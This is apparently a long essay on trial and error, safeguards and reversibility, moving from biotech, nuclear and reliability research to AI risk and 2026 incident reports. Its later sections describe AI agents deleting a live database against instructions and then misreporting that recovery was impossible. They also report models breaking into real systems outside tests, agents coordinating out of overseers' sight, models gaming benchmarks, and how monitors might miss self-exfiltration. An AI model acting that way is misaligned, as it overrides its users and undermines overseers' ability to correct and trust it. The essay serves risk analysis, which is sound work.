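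With these barriers in place, biologists could test their fears one at a time. Volunteers swallowed as many as ten billion K-12 bacteria, all of which died within a few days. Over two years, researchers repeatedly checked the stools of 64 people who worked with K-12 and never found it. Others deliberately tried to create a dangerous organism by putting the DNA of a virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and it caused illness much less often than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules as the results came in, and by spring 1982 it no longer prohibited any category of experiment.

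Some critics thought the NIH moved too fast. They pointed out that the one harmful combination was a new route of infection, and that scientists had an interest in ending the regulation of their own work. Morone and Woodhouse accept that the testing could have been more thorough, but still consider the case close to ideal, because the NIH started with strict rules and loosened them as it learned more.

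The NIH needed to know that K-12 was weak, which it could because geneticists had worked with the strain for more than thirty years, but it didn't need to predict which experiment would go wrong. It also needed a list of possible dangers, and scientists had identified at least sixteen categories of risk. The tests would have missed any danger not on the list, though the barriers might still have stopped it.

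Nuclear regulators started with the same strategy and had to give it up. Early reactors relied on a building strong enough to withstand the worst accident engineers thought credible. By the late 1960s reactors had become so large that nobody could guarantee the building would hold, so regulators concentrated on preventing accidents. That requires them to think of every way a serious accident could begin, and they can't learn from experience soon enough whether they have succeeded. If the acceptable chance of a serious accident is one in 10,000 per reactor per year, a country with 100 reactors would need about 300 years without one to be 95% confident it had met this goal. Deliberately melting down a reactor wouldn't settle the question either, because a meltdown can take many courses and each test would show only one.

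### What people must know to use each safeguard

Containment is one of several ways to make errors survivable. All of them require some knowledge of the system, but not a full explanation of how it works.

| Safeguard | How it helps | What people must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Limits the trial to a small part | That the part responds as the whole would, and that harm cannot spread from it |
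| Staged release | Widens the trial step by step | How long harm takes to appear |
| Containment | Keeps harm behind a barrier | What could get through the barrier |
| Safety margin | Keeps normal operation far from the limit | Roughly where the limit is, and how large disturbances can be |
| Backup or undo | Restores an earlier state | That the copy is sound, and that it includes everything that matters |
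| Near-miss reporting | Reveals faults before they do serious harm | Which small events could have led to a disaster |
| Simulation | Moves the trial to a model | That the model includes the causes of the failure |

Suppose a company plans to release a program to a million people, and a flaw in it will destroy the files of one user in 1,000. If everyone gets the program at once, about 1,000 people will lose their files. If the company starts with 3,000 users, it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss, and on average three people will lose their files.

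This works only if the company waits long enough between stages. Suppose it starts with 1,000 users and multiplies the number by ten every month, but the flaw takes three months to destroy anything. A million people will have the program by the time the first user complains.

Even a long pilot can miss a fault that depends on scale. Suppose the program does harm only when two users' copies conflict, and one pair of users in 50 million has conflicting copies. A pilot with 1,000 users contains about 500,000 pairs, so the company should expect 0.01 conflicts. A release to a million users has a thousand times as many users but about a million times as many pairs, roughly 500 billion, so the company should expect about 10,000 conflicts.

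Small tests showed some of the harms of early pesticides more clearly than others. When American beekeepers complained in the late nineteenth century that sprays were killing their bees, entomologists put a net over a tree and its bees and sprayed it as usual. Most of the bees died, and by the 1890s experts were advising farmers to wait until the trees had finished blossoming. A small test was enough because the harm was quick and stayed inside the net. Soil tests were less conclusive. A few gave cause for concern, but more reassuring ones got wider publicity, and by the 1920s some orchards had accumulated more than forty times the natural level of arsenic. Farmers then struggled to keep young trees alive. A short trial on one farm would also be unlikely to show resistance in insects, which develops over generations of spraying. Houseflies in Sweden were resistant to DDT two years after its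 introduction there.

Morone and Woodhouse suggest running several trials at once when results take too long to appear. The Manhattan Project did this with rival methods of enriching uranium because it had no time to try them one at a time. Running trials together saves time, but it doesn't necessarily save lives, because every trial starts before anyone has learned from the others.

Backups have a similar problem with time. If a laboratory keeps each night's copy of its records for 30 days, and a fault has been corrupting the records for 40 days, every copy is corrupt. The laboratory would have been safe with fewer copies spread over a longer period. The period it needs depends on how long a fault can go unnoticed, which is hard to know before the first fault occurs.

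In a simulation, the trial takes place on something other than the system at risk. The psychologist Donald Campbell called this vicarious selection, and Popper similarly wrote of letting our hypotheses die in our place. One of Campbell's examples was a blind person's cane, which bumps into obstacles in place of the body. The cane works because whatever stops it would usually stop the body too, but it gives no warning of a branch at head height. Likewise, pilots and air traffic controllers practise emergencies in simulators, where they can fail and try again, but only the emergencies that the designers thought of and knew how to imitate.

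### Wildavsky's case for taking risks

These safeguards cost money and take time, and some people think societies already spend too much on avoiding errors. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), argued that taking risks makes life safer. He attacked what he called "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try a new technology until its safety is certain. He had used the phrase as the title of a letter to a magazine in April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In it, he denied that the accident refuted his view that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all.

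Suppose ten new drugs are ready for use. Nine would each save 100 lives a year, and the tenth would kill 300 people before doctors noticed and withdrew it. Nobody can tell beforehand which one is harmful. Compared with banning all ten, allowing them would cause 300 deaths once but save 900 lives every year. Wildavsky wrote that the right test of a policy is "'Net benefit,' not 'no harm'" (quoted in Short 1990, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*).

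Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which tries to prevent harm, with resilience, which means learning from harm and recovering from it. He and Adam Wildavsky explain in an Econlib article that anticipation requires people to know what harm to expect, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires resources that are useful against many dangers, such as wealth, knowledge and the ability to organise. Trial and error builds up these resources, so a society that bans trials is less able to cope with dangers that nobody predicted. They cite an estimate that a 15% rise in income reduces risk for a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from the workplace. That estimate may overstate the effect of income, since good health also helps people earn more.

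According to Short, Wildavsky preferred anticipation where people can both predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Otherwise, he recommended relying mostly on resilience.

He also held that a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks, which he called the rule of sacrifice. Markets improve through bankruptcies and species adapt through deaths by the same mechanism, which works only if the whole survives the loss of the part. Ten years before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had acknowledged this limit in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, writing that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people would need to "anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover".

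Wildavsky's two conditions for anticipation leave out dangers that would be irreversible but that nobody can predict well. Such a danger fails the test of predictability, so the book's rule favours resilience, which is no help after an error from which nobody recovers. The earlier essay would call for anticipation, but people lack the knowledge for it. Containment and small pilots are most valuable in this case because they limit the loss without requiring an exact prediction of what will go wrong. Wildavsky also recommended sampling the unknown in small doses.

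Wildavsky reasoned that the benefits of new technology must outweigh its dangers, because people live longer despite a steady supply of new hazards. Short replies that scientists discovered many of these hazards by monitoring public health, and that governments might have done less monitoring if they had followed Wildavsky's preferences. Some of the increase in lifespan may therefore be due to anticipation. Short also questions the fairness of adding up benefits and harms across society, as Wildavsky did, because the people harmed by a trial are often not the people who gain from it, and a promise of general progress is unlikely to satisfy those who were harmed.

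### When the first error could be the last trial

In the mid-1980s researchers at Berkeley, where Wildavsky taught, began studying organisations that seemed to manage trials without errors. Bourrier (2011) reports in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* that the group rejected the idea that trial and error is the best way to manage risk. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin first studied the US air traffic control system, a Californian power company and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and later added the power company's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. They called these "high reliability organisations". La Porte and Paula Consolini explained in 1991 why such organisations avoid learning their main tasks by trial and error. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they do so "for fear that the first error will be the last trial".

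After long periods watching people at work, the researchers found that senior staff make the decisions in quiet times, but in an emergency, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. On the carriers, one crew member carries out a task while another watches. The ships also had twenty kinds of communication device, from radios to telephones powered by the speaker's voice, so that an urgent message could get through if one failed. Training never stops, partly because it helps people recognise hazards they have not met before.

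Schulman (2021) describes how these organisations decide what to watch. They begin with an event that must never happen, such as a release of radiation, and work backwards to the errors that could cause it. Then they look for conditions that make those errors more likely. Some are physical, such as a high temperature or a missing backup pump, and others concern people, such as noise in the control room or distrust between departments. Staff try to correct these conditions as soon as they appear. If they can't, they may stop work. An air traffic controller, for example, can announce "I find myself in unstudied conditions" and then close part of the airspace.

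This is still a form of error control. The organisation acts on deviations after they have begun, but it chooses to act on small, early ones, much as Ashby's thirsty animal turns back long before it dies. It also accepts some unnecessary shutdowns to avoid a disaster.

The method depends on a good understanding of the system, because someone has to know which small deviations lead to large ones. Schulman says these organisations run technology that is "well-understood on the basis of physical principles and long operational experience". That experience took decades to acquire. According to Roberts, American air traffic controllers in the 1930s tracked aircraft with maps, blackboards and boat-shaped weights, and had no direct radio link with the pilots. Today's controllers have inherited the lessons of that period, so their record doesn't show that people could run a new technology without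 errors from the start. Morone and Woodhouse regard air traffic control as an exception, because controllers have nearly complete information and things can go wrong in only a few ways.

The method also depends on having a safe way to stop. A nuclear operator who is unsure can shut down the reactor, and a pilot can refuse to take off, but a pilot who has doubts over the middle of an ocean has to keep flying.

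The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that if a system's parts interact in complex ways and each failure quickly sets off others, some accidents are unavoidable, however good the organisation and however careful its staff. The blog post *High reliability organizations* quotes him on Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators." In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of American nuclear weapons, Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with high reliability theory. He found a long series of close calls and sided largely with Perrow, even though the absence of any accidental nuclear explosion seemed to support high reliability theory.

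Schulman replies that the causes of major accidents are usually knowable. In accidents from Three Mile Island to the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, somebody knew of the fault or could have known. But investigators can usually find an ignored warning once they know what happened. To judge how useful such warnings are, we would also need to know how many similar ones were not followed by an accident.

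Perrow also suspected that the Berkeley researchers had grown too close to the people they studied. A more serious problem, which Roberts acknowledges, is that most of this research starts by picking organisations that already seem reliable. Suppose 100 nuclear plants each have a 1% chance of a disaster every year. After 20 years, about 82 would have a perfect record, and a researcher who visited one of these might attribute its luck to good habits. Luck is hard to rule out for a single nuclear plant, but it is a poor explanation for air traffic control, which handles thousands of flights every day and so has had many chances to fail. A stronger study would compare the habits of reliable organisations with those of similar ones that had accidents.

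### Keeping decisions correctable

High reliability organisations have had time to learn about their technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, asked what to do about technologies that are still new. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people could easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects appear only when a technology has spread and become part of economic and social life. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee smog or the problems of leaded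 petrol. Those problems are obvious today, but cities, jobs and habits now depend on cars.

Collingridge thought attempts to improve prediction would fail, and advised making decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can undo the damage quickly. He recommended keeping several technologies in use rather than depending on one, and choosing many small units over a few large ones.

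Suppose one large power station would supply the electricity a country needs for $1 billion, and twenty small stations would supply the same amount for $1.2 billion. If the design turns out to be flawed, a country that bought the large station has wasted $1 billion, while a country that built one small station first has wasted only $60 million. If the design is sound, the small stations cost an extra $200 million. On average, the small stations are the better choice if the chance of a flaw is above about 18%.

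This calculation also shows the weakness that *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) identifies. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and no one can tell how much to spend on it without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. Collingridge had ruled out such predictions for new technologies. Croy therefore recommends a weaker policy. When people know very little, they should develop several versions of a technology and make sure that at least some are easy to correct. They can choose between them as they learn more.

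In his defence, Collingridge argued that we can judge how correctable a system is from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. This is partly true, since we can see that a small power station is quicker to build and cheaper to abandon than a large one. But a spray can is also small, cheap and easy to replace, so by that standard the choice of CFCs as its propellant was highly correctable. Only someone who knew the chemistry of CFCs could have told how hard that choice would be to correct.

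The ozone layer was also a hard case for Morone and Woodhouse. They recognised that nobody can contain a change in the whole atmosphere or test it realistically in advance, but they thought the damage might be somewhat smaller than scientists first expected. They also thought countries were unlikely to act together. The Antarctic ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol soon proved them wrong on both points. Their encouraging finding that the United States had so far avoided catastrophe was therefore weaker evidence for the atmosphere than for genetic engineering, where biologists had looked for harm and failed to find it.

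### Irreversible actions by AI agents

Developers of AI agents, programs that use a computer to carry out tasks for someone, now rely on several of these safeguards. An agent may be able to delete files, send messages or spend money. Its developers can restrict what it can access, keep copies so that its user can undo its work, and have it ask before it does anything irreversible.

In January 2025 OpenAI published test results for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. The company gave an early version 100 typical tasks and found 13 mistakes that did some harm. The user could easily have reversed eight of them within minutes, but the other five were potentially severe or hard to undo, such as sending an email to the wrong person. OpenAI then trained the agent to ask for confirmation before important steps. In a larger test, the agent asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. That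 would prevent most mistakes of this kind, but if each case is independent, the agent has only a 43% chance of asking every time in a job with ten such steps.

Asking for confirmation works only if the agent recognises which steps are irreversible and the person reads the request before agreeing. People who have approved a hundred harmless steps may not look closely at the next one. They are more likely to pay attention if the agent asks only about the few irreversible steps.

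An undo mechanism can work even when the agent's judgement fails. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent then told him the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway, and the restoration worked. Replit responded by separating customers' development databases from their live ones, so that an agent could make mistakes on a copy.

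The backup saved Lemkin's data because the agent could not reach it. If the agent had also had permission to delete the backups, it could have made the loss permanent. Even a perfect backup covers only what is inside the system. If the agent had sent a message to every executive in the database, restoring the data would not have unsent the messages.

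## Whether advanced AI leaves room for trial and error

People can use backups to recover from the mistakes of today's AI agents, but some researchers expect that later systems could access the backups, mislead their overseers and resist being switched off. Trial and error would then depend on people surviving the errors, noticing them in time and being able to reverse them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, which he defined as those that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People's attitudes to danger come from wars, droughts and epidemics, which killed many but left survivors to learn from them. Bostrom thought humanity had probably faced no significant existential risk before the mid-twentieth century, apart from the small chance of a huge comet or asteroid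 impact, and so had no practice in dealing with such risks. He called for foresight, and for preventive action even if it required large sacrifices.

Given his definition, the conclusion can hardly be wrong, because an error from which humanity recovered would not have been existential. But the definition doesn't determine which errors with AI would be existential. It also doesn't rule out learning from smaller errors with the same causes, as long as they come first.

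### The first critical try

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that learning from smaller errors will not be enough to solve AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. Developers can correct a misaligned system while it is too weak to stop them, but beyond some level of ability such a system could kill everyone. Yudkowsky called the first attempt to run a system at that level the "first critical try".

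Yudkowsky thought that with a hundred years and unlimited retries, people could solve alignment as they solve other scientific problems. His example was the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that most neural networks used for decades before researchers found that a simpler function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, works better. He expected that people would still be using alignment's equivalent of the sigmoid on the first critical try.

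Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They distinguish the period before an AI system could stop people from correcting it from the period after. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second. Similarly, engineers can test a space probe on the ground but can seldom repair it after launch. Tests on a weak system may not show whether it behaves well because its goals are right or only because misbehaving would gain it nothing.

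Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky often treats two claims as one. Christiano accepts that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that people can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can, for example, deliberately produce alignment failures in small models and study them. He thinks the need to succeed the first time adds much more difficulty to the institutional problem than to the scientific one, because nothing forces a company to solve alignment before it builds a more powerful system.

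A short calculation shows where they disagree. Let p be the chance, before any tests, that a training method would work at the critical level. Suppose that a method that would work there always passes the tests on weaker systems, and that one that would fail there passes with probability c. If the method passes, the chance that it will work is

p / (p + (1 − p)·c).

With p at 50%, a pass raises the chance to 99% if c is 0.01 and to 83% if c is 0.2. If c is 1, the chance stays at 50% however many tests the method passes. Yudkowsky thinks c is close to 1 for the failures that matter, because they appear only in a system able to carry them through. Christiano's position holds only if c is well below 1. Nobody can measure c without a critical try. Developers can check how well tests on one generation of models predicted the behaviour of the next, but only while both are below the critical level.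 Tests that predicted well below that level could still mislead developers above it, as in the technician's trouble with ice.

Repeated testing can also make a pass less informative. Suppose an approach to alignment has a 50% chance of working in every version and a 50% chance of working in none, and each version of a bad approach has a 20% chance of passing the test. If developers try up to ten versions until one passes, a bad approach will pass 89% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that the approach works from 50% to only 53%.

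Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a similar problem with real models. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to game those benchmarks, much as Google's accidental penalty trained a model to leave shortcuts out of its written reasoning. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. For that reason, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, doubted in March whether the alignment tests used by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were sensitive enough.

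Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but was still very worried about future ones. These judgements are consistent if people can check the work of today's models in ways that will fail with more capable ones.

### Learning from each release

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made the best-known case for trial and error, which it calls "iterative deployment". *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explained that OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, so in 2019 it held back its language model GPT-2, partly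 as practice for that moment. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of more capable systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system". Releases reveal misuse that laboratory tests miss, and they give society time to adapt.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and concludes that "with the right choices, we can make [the risks] very small".

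Ashby defended error control on the grounds that small errors can guard against large ones. Applied to AI, this would mean using the small errors in each release to prevent large ones later. The approach works well for faults that users notice and the company can fix, such as a chatbot that flatters people or gives bad medical advice. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one whose weights (the numbers that define it) are on the internet.

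The defence of trial and error assumes that danger grows gradually, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI takes for granted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". OpenAI accepted in its 2023 essay that the balance of benefits and harms could shift, and said it would then change its deployment plans.

Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, including for AI research, and Anthropic's report covers one model that the company had not released at all. If a model's most dangerous errors would happen during internal use, public feedback would come too late to prevent them.

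### Slow diffusion as a source of time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident that there will be time to correct mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or insurers ask for evidence.

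"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes a system's capability from its power, which it gains only as people grant it. The paper predicts that organisations will demand a good record in minor tasks before trusting a system with major ones. They would then usually discover misalignment while the stakes were low.

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Wildavsky, favour resilience over attempts to prevent one predicted catastrophe. They would strengthen defences that are useful whatever happens, such as computer security and the monitoring of new diseases. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few organisations, partly because a failure at one of them would then affect everyone.

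If they are right about the speed, AI does well on all three counts. Each error would affect a limited part of society, many users would be watching, and organisations would not yet depend on the system too heavily to go back. Their case is weakest for AI companies, which face few of the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now produce most of the leading AI companies' code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises a critic of Anthropic who points out that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Slow diffusion through hospitals and banks gives little protection against an error inside a company using AI to build more AI.

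A good record in minor tasks is also no better evidence than the tests on weaker systems were, because a deceptive system may behave well in minor tasks, just as an employee planning a theft may be honest with petty cash. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem that developers can study and reduce, so the disagreement is again about the value of c.

### When each step looks like an improvement

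Slow change can also be hard to correct. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing control.

They begin with the reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people. People vote, choose what to buy, and complain. These systems have also always needed people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, while ideas spread through human minds. A government that mistreats its citizens risks strikes, lost revenue, and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI can do all this work more cheaply, these systems will need people less, and people will have less influence over them.

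Each step can happen without a mistake or a malicious system. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors have done so. As wages become a smaller share of the economy, the government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies instead of workers, and has less reason to listen to workers. Officials use AI to write and apply rules, which become too complicated for citizens to understand. People also get more of their reading, viewing and companionship from AI, which affects whether they object to these changes.

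Changes in one area also weaken the remedies in another. People usually correct the economy through the state, and the state through elections, protest and the press. Kulveit and colleagues think that if all of these weaken together, people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and amount to an existential catastrophe.

Gradual disempowerment is a disturbance that weakens the regulator itself, whereas the cold flask in the water bath left the heater in working order. Suppose people's influence over important decisions falls by 5% a year, and they need at least half of their original influence to reverse the trend. They pass the point of no return in the fourteenth year, although the loss in any single year was small. If the harm becomes obvious only after twenty years, they will have 36% of their original influence left, which is too little to reverse the trend.

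People may also get no signal that anything is wrong. Ashby's hunt-and-stick regulator changes its action only when its input is "bad", but cheaper goods and quicker services register as "good". Popper relied on the people who suffer from errors to recognise them, but with advanced AI, people might be comfortable for years while losing the means to object.

| | A coding agent deletes a database | An AI system takes control | Gradual disempowerment |
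|---|---|---|---|
| Would people survive the error? | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes, at every step for a long time |
| Would they notice in time? | Usually | Perhaps not | They would see the changes but might not regard them as errors |
| Could they reverse it? | Often, from a backup | No | At first, but less and less easily |

A developer who prepares only for a first critical try could miss this danger, because there may be no such try. A government that corrects harms as they appear could also miss it, because correction might not seem urgent until it was no longer possible. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring human influence directly, for instance in the economy and government, and protecting it before it visibly fails. These measurements would serve the same purpose as the meter on the water bath's heater.

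The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in a 2025 LessWrong comment that the scenario is implausible if developers can, at little extra cost, make each AI system do what its designers intend. People could then ask their own AI systems whether they were losing influence, and have those systems act on their behalf. He is more worried that a few people might use AI to seize power, which would call for different safeguards.

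Honest AI advisers would help people notice the problem. They would help less against competition, since a company or country that kept people in charge despite the disadvantages could fall behind one that did not. Kulveit made a similar reply in a later essay, complaining that such objections tend to move the hard part of the problem elsewhere without solving it.

Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes often pay less attention to their citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict, but Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Norway already had strong institutions, which suggests that disempowerment is avoidable and that protections should be built before people's labour loses its value. The overall argument is still a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose influence, but nobody has shown that the decline would go so far, or that people would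 fail to organise against it while they still could.

### The errors of 2026

In 2026 several AI agents caused or nearly caused real harm, and these incidents give some evidence of how well developers can notice and correct errors. In one, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

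Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that people decide how much power to give a system, because the partner gave the models this access without knowing it.

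Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access, and the company found the fourth incident, from January, only in August, while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other incidents as serious.

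OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it told the public. Others cannot respond to an error that only the developer can see.

People survived all these errors and corrected much of what had caused them. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training afterwards to improve safety. Christiano's claim that weaker systems can supply useful evidence looks right so far. These cases do not weaken Yudkowsky's argument, because none of the systems was capable enough to prevent its own correction.

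Anthropic's risk report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. For most reversible threats, the company reasons that a model causing harm would probably make many attempts, that monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then stop it. If a monitor has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one of thirty. If a single attempt is enough to cause irreversible harm, the chance of catching it is only 10%. Anthropic's examples of irreversible threats include a model that copies itself to outside computers and keeps running there. The company thinks it could probably prevent catastrophic harm from these threats too, but this requires safeguards that work the first time.

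Much of the report also relies on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them undermine oversight without leaving evidence. The lack of evidence of serious misalignment is reassuring only if this claim is true, because a dangerous model with those capabilities could produce the same clean record.

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They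 had seen only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review, though it redacted nothing.

On this account, people can survive errors with current models because the models are weak, and they will no longer be able to if the models keep improving. A developer's errors could then go from survivable to fatal without any change in its test results.

The developer might not recognise a critical try. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of this ability have saturated, so they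 can no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. The post also reports that Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in the filters against chemical and biological misuse.

Outsiders have less evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check them against the redacted evidence. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

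### How much time a delay buys

If detection is slow and more capable models are coming, developers can try to postpone the point of no return. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that the company wanted time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

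In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives these median estimates of how long such measures would delay dangerous capabilities, all of them very uncertain.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
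| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

The six-week delay has little effect in this model because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new AI model, which slows the process by which one AI model helps build the next.

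These figures measure how long the danger is delayed, but not how much safer people will be when it arrives. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft of the weights even if dangerous capabilities arrived only three days later than they otherwise would have. The benefit of waiting depends on what people learn or repair in the meantime, as it does for the owner of the development site.

Amodei wants legislation to impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let the government block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland supports both proposals but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to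 gain time to negotiate one. The two disagree mainly about how soon people could learn to align much more capable systems with high confidence.

Lifland's longer slowdown is safer if alignment proves hard, provided China agrees or the United States can keep its lead. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, so the United States can't wait alone for years without losing it. A voluntary delay also lasts only as long as a company is willing to accept the disadvantages. Critics have pointed out that Anthropic's latest safety policy dropped the company's earlier commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

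The length of a waiting period should depend on how long it takes to find a serious fault. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in, far longer than a waiting period of 14 or even 90 days. But the evidence was in its records the whole time, so a thorough search could have found the break-in within two weeks. A fault that leaves no evidence until the model is more capable or has more access would not be found in either period.
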